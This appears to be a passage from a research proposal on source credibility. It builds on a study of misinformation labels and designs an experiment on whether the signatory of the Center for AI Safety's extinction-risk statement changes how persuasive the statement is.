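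Researchers should expect the source of a warning to make only a small difference. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) studied a different kind of warning, the labels that social media sites put on false posts. He showed 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter eight posts, half of them false, and varied only the label's supposed source: the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Every label reduced trust in the false posts, and the AI label worked slightly better than the rest. Its advantage was clearest among people who distrusted news organisations. Having a label mattered more than who issued it, and the issuer's effect depended on whom the reader already trusted.

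No published experiment seems to have applied this design to warnings of catastrophe from the people who give them. Researchers could do so without deceiving anyone by using the Center for AI Safety's statement, because executives, academics, politicians and at least one famous former AI company employee, Hinton, all signed the same sentence. Five groups would read the statement with a truthful description of one signatory's role: the head of an AI company, a researcher still employed at one, a researcher who had left, a university professor or a member of Congress. A sixth group would see no signatory, which would show whether trusted speakers make the message more persuasive or distrusted ones make it less so. Hovland and Weiss had no such baseline. Leaving out the signatories' names would keep fame from distorting the comparison.

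Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two speakers four times out of five would take about 700 people per group, or 4,200 in all. The researchers should measure beliefs before the statement, straight afterwards, and again a month later without mentioning the speaker, to see whether the effect of the name fades. They should also offer each person a chance to write to a legislator, since people who are concerned don't always act. In a further round, they could also tell half the readers what the speaker stood to gain or lose.

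Two more questions would help test whether a signature persuades people as much as it should. Before revealing who signed a warning, the researchers could ask how likely the head of an AI company would be to sign it if the danger were serious, and how likely if it were not. Suppose a reader answers 90 and 60 per cent. If she previously put the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent, her answers imply that the signature should raise it to about 14 per cent. If her estimate rises to 30 per cent, the signature has persuaded her more than her own answers justify.
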